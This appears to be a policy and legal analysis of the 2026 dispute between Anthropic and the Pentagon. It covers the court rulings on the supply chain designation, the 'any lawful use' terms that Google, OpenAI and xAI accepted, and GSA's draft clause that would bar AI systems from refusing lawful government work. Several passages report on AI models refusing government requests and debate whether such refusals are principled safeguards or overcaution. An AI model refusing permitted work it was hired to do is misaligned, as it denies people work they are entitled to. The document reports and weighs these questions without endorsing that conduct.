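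The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority for the contractor ban but argued that his post therefore had no legal effect and the court should ignore it. Lin rejected this argument because it would let an agency avoid review by exceeding its powers. The defense secretary had issued a plain order, and companies had reason to obey it.

Anthropic lost one claim. Lin held that the company had not shown that the president lacked the power to order every agency to stop using its products. She ruled against the Pentagon and eight other agencies because they had carried out a retaliatory punishment. A future president who gave a similar order for a better reason, and without first denouncing the company, might therefore win.

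### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box" at the argument in May.

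On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, Anthropic fits the law's definition because it trains Claude to decline some requests. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

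The majority then had to find enough evidence of risk. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and said the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software contractor. The majority thought the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

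Lin had considered the same episode and seen no reason to expect sabotage. Both judgments could be right, since a buyer can reasonably doubt that a product will do what the buyer wants and still not suspect the seller of sabotaging it. The D.C. Circuit reads the 2018 law as requiring only such doubt.

The majority did not find Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models persuasive, because the military cannot use one version forever and Anthropic trains every replacement. Every other developer also trains the replacements for its own models.

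The 2018 law also required the Pentagon to rule out less intrusive measures. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than investigate how each major contractor used Claude, which would have been slow and expensive. That concern is reasonable for a department with thousands of suppliers, but a total ban is nearly always simpler than a partial one. If simplicity is enough to satisfy the requirement, it will rarely prevent a total ban.

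On free speech, the court agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy. But it held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Katsas described the speech more narrowly than Lin had. Lin focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, which is much harder to separate from the contract dispute than the company's general views on regulation.

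The majority also found no harmful error in the timing of the notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority reasoned that, given this refusal, the company could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. Lin had rejected a similar argument about section 3252, and her view seems more realistic. Hegseth had told the public on February 27 that his decision was "final", and an official who has said that is less likely to change his mind than one who has not yet decided.

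The two courts do not conflict on section 3252. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about that narrower law. The courts disagree mainly about why the government acted and how much notice Anthropic deserved.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the definition alone. In her view, Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the 2018 law. (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in a litigation database, has this backward and reports that she thought it was.)

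She began with the words around "manipulate". Because Congress had listed it after sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, she took it to mean a similarly subversive act, done intentionally and by deception. The law's history also suggested to her that Congress had been thinking of "nefarious actors". She did not believe Congress had meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked.

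The text gives some support to both readings. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others may not require malice. Congress also chose "any person" here, eight years after it used "an adversary" in section 3252. But it may have chosen the broader phrase only to cover criminals and rogue employees as well as foreign spies. It is also odd to read a list that starts with sabotage as covering software license terms.

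Henderson's most persuasive argument was about the consequences of the majority's reading. Under that reading, she wrote, a contractor that can enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable counts as a certain manipulator rather than just a risk. Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or face designation itself. This would give the Pentagon considerable power over companies it has never threatened, because they have all seen what it can do.

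### Choosing another supplier or punishing a refusal

Both cases were about what the Pentagon could do, besides stop buying Claude, to a company that said no. Nobody disputed that it could stop buying, and Lin wrote that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

Fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic, and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and investors. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta joined one brief. Technology trade associations told the California court that the penalties had already led to canceled contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight people who work in AI warned the same court that the penalties would discourage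 experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

The America First Policy Institute filed the brief for the government, and its senior fellow Joel Thayer repeated the Pentagon's argument about democratic control of the military. After the California ruling, Thayer agreed with Lin that national security should not exempt the government from judicial review. But he said that a supplier could not expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

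Thayer's argument gives the Pentagon a strong reason to stop using Claude. It also gives the department a fair reason to keep Claude out of systems that contractors build for it, since a buyer that rejects a component will not want it inside other products it buys. It gives no reason to ban Claude from contractors' civilian work or from agencies with no role in national security.

The hardest case is therefore exclusion from contractors' military work. The D.C. Circuit treats this as a lawful way to protect the supply chain, but the Pentagon could achieve much of the same result with an ordinary specification of the software contractors may use on a project. A formal designation adds a public finding that the supplier endangers national security, which can also hurt the supplier's business with customers that do no military work.

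### What a supplier that refuses can expect

After the two rulings, the government's options against a company that declines an "any lawful use" term look like this:

| Government response | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy from a competitor | Lawful, as both courts accept |
| Exclude the supplier from Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them, using the 2018 law | Lawful under the D.C. Circuit's ruling |
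| Impose a similar exclusion using section 3252 | Unlawful under the California ruling without some reason to suspect covert sabotage |
| Order every federal agency to stop using the supplier | Unlawful if done to punish speech; otherwise unsettled |
| Forbid contractors all business with the supplier | Unlawful, since no statute authorizes it |

A Pentagon lawyer choosing between the two supply chain laws would now use the 2018 one. It has the looser definition, and every challenge goes to a court that has already accepted the Pentagon's interpretation. The supplier can't count on advance warning, because the department can claim urgency and hear the supplier's objections later. Other agencies can use the law too, though each agency head must make a separate finding.

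The exclusion is still far less costly than the contractor ban Hegseth announced. The hypothetical company gets $200 million a year from a defense ministry and $3 billion from the ministry's contractors, and would lose $800 million by dropping a safeguard. Suppose an exclusion covers only the contractors' work for the ministry, which accounts for a tenth of their spending with the company. *G* is then $200 million and *B* is $300 million, so refusing costs $500 million and the company keeps its safeguard. If nervous contractors cancel another 15 percent of their total spending, *B* rises to $750 million and refusing costs $950 million. The company would then lose less money by dropping the safeguard, even though the law didn't require the additional cancellations.

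Contractors are likely to be nervous about using Anthropic's products, because they can replace one AI model with another fairly cheaply, while losing a military contract could ruin them. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

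A supplier may also wonder whether to refuse quietly. Under the California ruling, a supplier that criticizes the government publicly gains constitutional protection, and officials who mention the criticism in their memos weaken their own case. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can exclude a company for the refusal itself, so speaking out adds little protection and may annoy the Pentagon. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors may become more careful about publicizing their disputes with the department. If they do, the public will learn less about which safeguards the government has asked AI companies to remove.

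### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues, much as Henderson did, that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's statements described a different kind of threat.

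The request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit was still pending in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panel rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and judges may be more reluctant to intervene in military purchasing than in other areas. Even if the court agrees to a rehearing, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude unless the judges order otherwise.

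### How well the courts worked as a check

Judge Lin suspended the widest penalties, the contractor ban and the president's order, within a month, before most customers had to decide whether to leave Anthropic. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order to restore the penalties.

The courts were much slower to settle the narrower penalty. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide the case, even on an accelerated schedule. By then the Pentagon had moved most of its work to other suppliers, so it might have had little left for Anthropic even if the company had won in September.

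Lin's ruling also helped Anthropic less inside the Pentagon than its language suggests. She found the section 3252 designation unlawful, but the designation under the 2018 law still kept Claude out of the department's systems. The ruling helped Anthropic mainly by protecting its business with civilian agencies and with contractors for their non-military work.

Neither court could make the Pentagon a willing customer. Lin decided to cancel the section 3252 designation and the contractor ban and to permanently bar the unlawful penalties, but she left the department free to end its contracts by lawful means. In the supplier's inequality, the courts protected much of *B*, the business that the government could block, and almost none of *G*, the government's own purchases. That may be enough for a company with large outside sales to keep a safeguard, but it would not help a shipyard whose only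 customer is the Navy.

The courts also issued orders rather than awarding compensation, so Anthropic recovered nothing for the customers it had already lost. Fighting the government in two courts at once also takes money and patience. Anthropic had billions of dollars in revenue and the support of much of its industry. A small AI company facing the same threat might have accepted the contract term before any judge heard the case.

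### What Congress did

Congress influenced the dispute mainly through laws it had passed years before. Section 3252 gives it a modest supervisory role by requiring the defense secretary, before excluding a supplier, to tell certain committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that left this out, and they did not ask for more information.

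The government argued that the omission had therefore done no harm. Lin replied that no one could tell from the committees' silence what they would have done with a proper explanation. Still, a duty to report to Congress is a weak restraint if nobody there objects to an incomplete report.

Congress has also relied on reporting requirements for autonomous weapons. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes its policy on these weapons, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on their approval and deployment. These rules inform lawmakers but do not impose the limit Anthropic wanted.

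The "any lawful use" term makes legislation more important, because a company that accepts it leaves it to the law to limit how its model is used. If Congress restricted AI surveillance of Americans, the restriction would apply no matter which company's model the Pentagon used, and elected officials would have set it.

Congress could also narrow the 2018 law, either by changing "any person" to "an adversary" or by stating that a restriction disclosed in a contract is not manipulation. The annual defense authorization bill would be a natural vehicle, since section 3252 started out in one. But a president who wanted to keep using the law could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

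## The terms Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted

In 2018, eight years before Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, Google gave up military AI work after its employees protested. It had been the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video and help find targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project, and several resigned. Management first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it. Google also published a set of principles in which it pledged to build no AI for weapons and none for surveillance that breaks international norms.

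Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes how Google returned to military work. In February 2025 it removed the pledge from its website. That July it accepted one of the Pentagon's four prototype awards, and in December its Gemini models became the first on the GenAI.mil platform. On April 27, 2026, it amended its contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The same day, more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse such a deal (The Next Web, *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*). Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

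### Why the staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

The 2026 protest letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, compared with thousands in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers' position. After Maven, Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, said many colleagues didn't know about the new deal because the company never clearly announced the negotiations. So *W* in the supplier's inequality, the cost of losing staff who object, had probably fallen.

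Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic's treatment suggested refusing could hurt a company's business.

The contract's value explains much less. Google had revenue of $402 billion in 2025, according to Gizmodo, so it takes in $200 million, the ceiling of its 2025 award, in less than five hours. The Pentagon's threats can't explain Google's first step, dropping its pledge, because that came eleven months before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms in his memo.

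Google still declines some military projects. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported. So it kept some say over what it would build but gave up most of its say over how the Pentagon would use Gemini.

Google's April contract mentions Anthropic's two concerns, stating that Gemini "is not intended" and "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. A week earlier, ExecutiveGov's *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (2026) had described draft language that would prevent use in autonomous weapons without a human in the loop. Either the term became weaker during the talks or the early description was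 imprecise.

Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which relied on reporting by The Information. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, Google gave up its usage policy, and the Pentagon can also ask it to change the software around the model.

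### OpenAI's agreement, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until 2024. TechRadar reported that the Pentagon still used OpenAI's models during the ban through Microsoft, which had a license to the technology and whose cloud service was not subject to OpenAI's policies.

On February 23, 2026, a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close" to a deal on classified work. They reached one on February 27, hours after Hegseth announced the penalties against Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the company had rushed. OpenAI published extracts from the agreement on February 28 in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added stricter language on surveillance on March 2. The two sides had not formally signed the revised version as of March 3, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon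 contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", much the same standard that Anthropic had refused. Most of the limits on that use refer to existing law. The models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But no American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out to Hegseth in a July letter (Warren, 2026). The limit therefore depends on the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

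Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, objects that the directive does not define "appropriate" and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive whenever it likes. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The weapons clause supports OpenAI because it cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023. But the general permission for lawful purposes has no date, and the expert doubted that it would stay fixed if the law changed. Even a fixed directive would leave the Pentagon to judge how much human control is appropriate.

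On surveillance, the February text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing legal authorities. This left a gap, because the government can lawfully buy a great deal of personal data. The March 2 text is stricter. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and forbids the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

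The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban fits with existing law, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, thinks the structure of the published text favors the second, narrower reading, with the Pentagon as the interpreter. A good argument against that reading is that buying personal data is mostly legal, so the sentence about purchased data would have almost no effect if the ban covered only illegal surveillance. A court would probably hesitate to read the ban that way, but it would be difficult to get the question to a court before the surveillance has taken place.

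The word "intentionally" is the amendment's weaker point. The contract extracts do not define domestic surveillance, and Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may exclude information about Americans that a model produces as a by-product of another task. If so, the Pentagon could comply by describing the task differently.

OpenAI also announced that it would not provide its services to the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, without a new agreement. That would be a substantial limit, since these agencies do much of the government's surveillance. OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" this limit but did not quote a contract clause containing it.

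### A surveillance example

Suppose a security office at an army base is looking for foreign agents. It buys a year of shopping and app-use records on 2 million people from a data broker and asks an AI model to pick out anyone whose habits resemble those of known agents. The model returns 3,000 names, nearly all of them Americans, with notes on each person's routines, friends and likely politics. The search may well be legal, because the government can analyze most data it has bought, except some phone location records, as Astral Codex Ten explains.

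If the supplier decides what "mass surveillance" means, as Anthropic wanted, it can call this a violation even if the search is legal, because the office has no particular reason to suspect any of the 2 million people. The office must then stop the search or find another model. If the 3,000 names include a real foreign agent, the delay could do harm, and the supplier's staff may never have seen the intelligence that prompted the search.

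If the government decides, the outcome depends on its lawyers, who could easily approve the search under OpenAI's February wording. The March wording gives OpenAI a far better case because it mentions the kind of purchased data the office is using. But the lawyers could still say that the office was looking for foreign agents and did not deliberately monitor Americans. OpenAI could object that nearly everyone in the data was American and that the office knew it. The office would have had its 3,000 profiles for months by the time the two sides settled the dispute.

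### OpenAI's case for technical controls

OpenAI argues that this kind of dispute should rarely arise, because its software would block the search. It claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The models run only in the cloud, never on a weapon or other device in the field. OpenAI operates what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers (programs that check how people are using a model) that it can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says other AI companies reduced or removed their technical guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

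Evidence from Anthropic's lawsuit partly supports this, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two prohibitions. A working classifier could stop the army office before the model produced any names. Tillipman criticizes the contract but agrees that the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection.

The cloud-only rule restricts less than OpenAI suggests. An AI model in a data center can steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does, so keeping the model off the drone doesn't rule out an autonomous weapon. Current language models are also too large and slow to run on a drone, according to the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan, so for now the rule mostly forbids something that wouldn't work well.

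A more serious problem arises if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, but the contract permits use for all lawful purposes. It is unclear from the published extracts which takes priority. In his memo, Hegseth had told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman seemed to accept that OpenAI's control depends on the Pentagon tolerating it. He told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

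Outsiders can check little of this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendments. The amendments provide for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands, which supports the company's claim about its staff, but the readable text describes them as helping personnel use the system, not as supervising that use.

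### xAI and the other companies

xAI agreed to classified use of its Grok model by February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. A defense official confirmed the agreement to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), which reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The company did not respond to a request for comment.

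Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, described the terms more mildly. In a post quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, he wrote that the contracts with OpenAI and xAI cite existing legal authorities and include "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms", and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. Lewin was defending the administration against the charge that it had treated Anthropic unfairly, and he did not say what xAI's mechanisms were. Altman predicted that xAI would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want", but he runs a competing company, and his guess is weak evidence of what xAI signed.

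On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and mentions no restrictions. In it, the department praises developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for its missions.

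The eight contracts may still differ. In her July letter, Warren wrote that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the lawful-use standard. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether any had received narrower wording than Anthropic was offered in February. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model.

Commenting on Google's own agreement, a spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This is much weaker than a contractual ban, but employees can at least hold the company to the statement.

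### Contracts, monitoring and trained refusals

A company can loosen its contract without changing its monitoring or the refusals it has trained into its model. This is what the public evidence shows for each company:

| Company | Contract terms | Monitoring and filters | Trained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Loosened: any lawful purpose, with limits that experts consider unenforceable | Promised to adjust them on request; no public evidence of an actual change | No known change |
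| OpenAI | Loosened in 2024 and February 2026; surveillance limit tightened in March 2026 | Run by OpenAI, by its own account; the oversight section is secret | Pentagon asked for fewer; OpenAI says it declined |
| xAI | Accepts all lawful use; full terms unpublished | "Mutually agreed" mechanisms, not described | Nothing public |
| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Accept lawful operational use; full terms unpublished | Nothing public | Nothing public |

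The best evidence about trained refusals concerns a request from the Pentagon. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was the Pentagon's draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it.

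A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. The Pentagon then said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The February 27 amendments have a section on the same mission models, but the government blacked out its text. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and both sides now agree on it. It also shows that the Pentagon wanted to change the model's behavior as well as the contract.

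The request for "minimal refusal rates" has a fair military reason. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. That refusal is sensible for the public but no use to an air force planner whose job is to choose targets lawfully. A model could make fewer refusals of that kind and still refuse to help with a massacre, but the phrase "minimal refusal rates" does not distinguish between the two kinds of refusal.

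By September the Pentagon had begun early deployments of "military-tuned" models, according to Vincent. Tuning might reduce refusals, or it might only teach a model military vocabulary and paperwork. Giving the same prompts to the commercial and military versions would show whether the military version refuses less, but outside researchers can't test a model on a classified network.

### Pressure from rivals, staff and customers

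A supplier's refusal has little effect if the buyer can get the same product from someone else. The Pentagon's behavior in February fits this account. After xAI agreed to its terms, the Pentagon sped up talks with Google and OpenAI while preparing for a break with Anthropic. Officials later hoped that the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cited. The Pentagon said it signed so many companies to avoid depending on any one of them. That was also a good reason, because Claude had been the only model on its most sensitive systems.

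A rival willing to accept the Pentagon's terms puts pressure on Anthropic only if its product is good enough to replace Claude. According to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*, officials did not consider Grok as advanced or reliable as Claude and admitted that replacing Claude with it would be difficult. Gizmodo, citing Reuters, reported that federal agencies had been slow to adopt Grok. xAI's agreement alone probably put limited pressure on Anthropic. OpenAI's agreement mattered more because it gave the Pentagon a second supplier of leading models for classified work.

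Staff and customers pushed the other way. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. A boycott of ChatGPT helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store, and at least one senior OpenAI employee resigned. Within a weekend, OpenAI had lost customers (*S* in the inequality) and upset some of its staff (*W*). It announced its stricter surveillance terms three days after the original deal, and Tillipman attributes the change to this backlash, not to any formal legal review.

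The Pentagon's quick agreement suggests that its position was less rigid than Hegseth's ultimatum implied. Tech Policy Press asked how restrictions that the administration had called a veto could become acceptable. Tillipman argues that OpenAI tied its limits to laws that the government interprets, whereas Anthropic wanted to enforce its own limits. On that view, the Pentagon could accept limits on surveillance as long as it kept the power to interpret them.

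The protest had a narrow effect. It didn't change OpenAI's weapons clause, and it doesn't seem to have raised the standard for other companies. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Two months later Google signed a contract that lacks even OpenAI's guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, according to Bullock. He cautioned that less is known of OpenAI's contract than of Google's, so unpublished terms may weaken OpenAI's guarantee.

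Competition therefore seems to have led all eight companies to accept the main permission, while protest improved one limit in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI was unusually vulnerable to protest because ChatGPT's users could switch to Claude in minutes and because it had published enough of its contract for critics to challenge the details. Later amendments may not face the same pressure, because employees and customers can't easily object to the oversight rules or the description of OpenAI's mission models while the government keeps both secret.

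## Purchasing rules for civilian agencies, states and cities

The Pentagon bargained with a few AI companies one at a time, but civilian agencies mostly buy AI on standard terms, so one new term can reach every supplier that sells to them. Since 2025 the federal government has rewritten its terms to favor models it considers politically neutral. In March 2026 it also proposed to stop models from refusing an agency's lawful work because of the supplier's own policies. California and a coalition of local governments have instead used purchasing to ask suppliers for more evidence about how their tools behave.

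### The order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It barred agencies from buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, unless the models follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Russell Vought, the White House budget director, explained how to apply the principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo usually called M-26-04.

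The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

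At a minimum, a supplier must give the agency its usage policy, a summary of the model (usually called a model card or system card), guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can ask for more, including the results of bias tests, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The memo advises agencies not to demand the most sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights.

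Agencies should treat these requirements as material to a supplier's eligibility and payment. If a supplier breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for default. A default termination is worse for the supplier than a termination for convenience because it goes on the supplier's record and can leave the supplier owing the government money.

The memo covers every new federal order for a language model. Where practicable, agencies should also add its requirements to existing contracts before extending them. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged their managers to apply the principles where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

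The disclosure rules could make federal purchasing more transparent. An agency that reads the usage policy before signing learns which requests the supplier prohibits, rather than finding out mid-project. But suppliers write most of the evidence themselves. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Agencies that read a model's system prompt also need to test its answers, because a developer can tell a model to be neutral and still get slanted answers. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found contradictory claims about how reliably they control a model.

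The neutrality principle is more likely to discourage safeguards. If a model declines to write a joke about a religious minority, the supplier may see the refusal as protection against harassment, while an official may see it as an ideological judgment. The memo sets no threshold for distinguishing the two. Safeguards against biological weapons have no obvious political slant, so a supplier worried about defaulting on its contract would have little reason to weaken them, but it would have good reason to remove safeguards on politically contested subjects. It might be able to keep some of these by disclosing them, since the order allows judgments that users can readily see.

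An agency may also ask which changes a supplier made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. Read literally, that includes California as well as the European Union. Answering takes little effort, but a supplier may fear that officials will view it less favorably for complying with a state's safety rules.

### The draft clause of March 2026

On March 6, 2026, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a standard AI clause for its contracts. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a law firm's note, discussed the clause in the context of that dispute. The timing is only weak evidence that the dispute prompted the clause, because the draft is dated February and GSA was probably working on it before the final break with Anthropic. However,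 the clause's broad license closely resembles the "any lawful use" term in Hegseth's January memo.

GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave agencies a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not refuse to produce an answer or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would also override the supplier's commercial terms, including terms the government had already accepted.

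The bar on refusals would have affected each kind of safeguard differently. A usage policy would have had no force where it prohibited lawful government work, and the supplier would have had to switch off any filter that enforced the policy by blocking such work. Refusals trained into the model were a harder case, because GSA wrote that the bar did not require retraining or changes to the model's weights. A supplier whose model still refused might have breached the clause without having to fix the model.

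An agency and a supplier could also avoid the prohibition by agreeing to revise the license terms in an individual order. A company with a product the agency badly wanted might have kept a safeguard that way, but a small reseller probably could not have.

The government has a practical reason for wanting fewer refusals. Civilian agencies investigate drug trafficking, study dangerous diseases and analyze fraud, and many of their ordinary questions would look suspicious from an anonymous member of the public. The commercial version of Claude had already refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A supplier that can't see why an official is asking can't easily judge whether to help. This supports adjusting filters for an agency's mission, but it is a weaker reason for removing every limit the supplier chose.

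Other parts of the draft would have given the government more control over safety. The draft required suppliers to report within seven days any change that materially weakened guardrails or increased bias. They also had to make reasonable efforts to let the agency test a major new version for 30 days before they withdrew the old one. The draft let agencies run their own tests at any time and required systems to summarize their intermediate steps so that people could check them.

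Suppliers also had to report confirmed or suspected incidents within 72 hours, send daily updates until they were resolved, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. GSA took its definition of "incident" from a federal information security law. That definition would clearly cover a theft of government data but generally not dangerous advice from a chatbot.

The ban on foreign AI applied to any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. GSA worried that a foreign owner could secretly alter a model in ways that affected government data or decisions. But American companies routinely build products with open-source parts written abroad, so the ban could have excluded many domestic products too.

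### How the clause changed

Contractors objected to the foreign-AI ban, the unlimited license and GSA's reliance on informal rulemaking, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA extended the comment period and on June 17 published a new draft, which applied only where a model processed government data. Its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), described the clause as basic protection for data inside language models.

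Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compared the two drafts and found that the June one narrowed the license from any lawful purpose to only the work described in the contract and the features the supplier sold commercially. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license but still wanted a clearer scope and a phased start.

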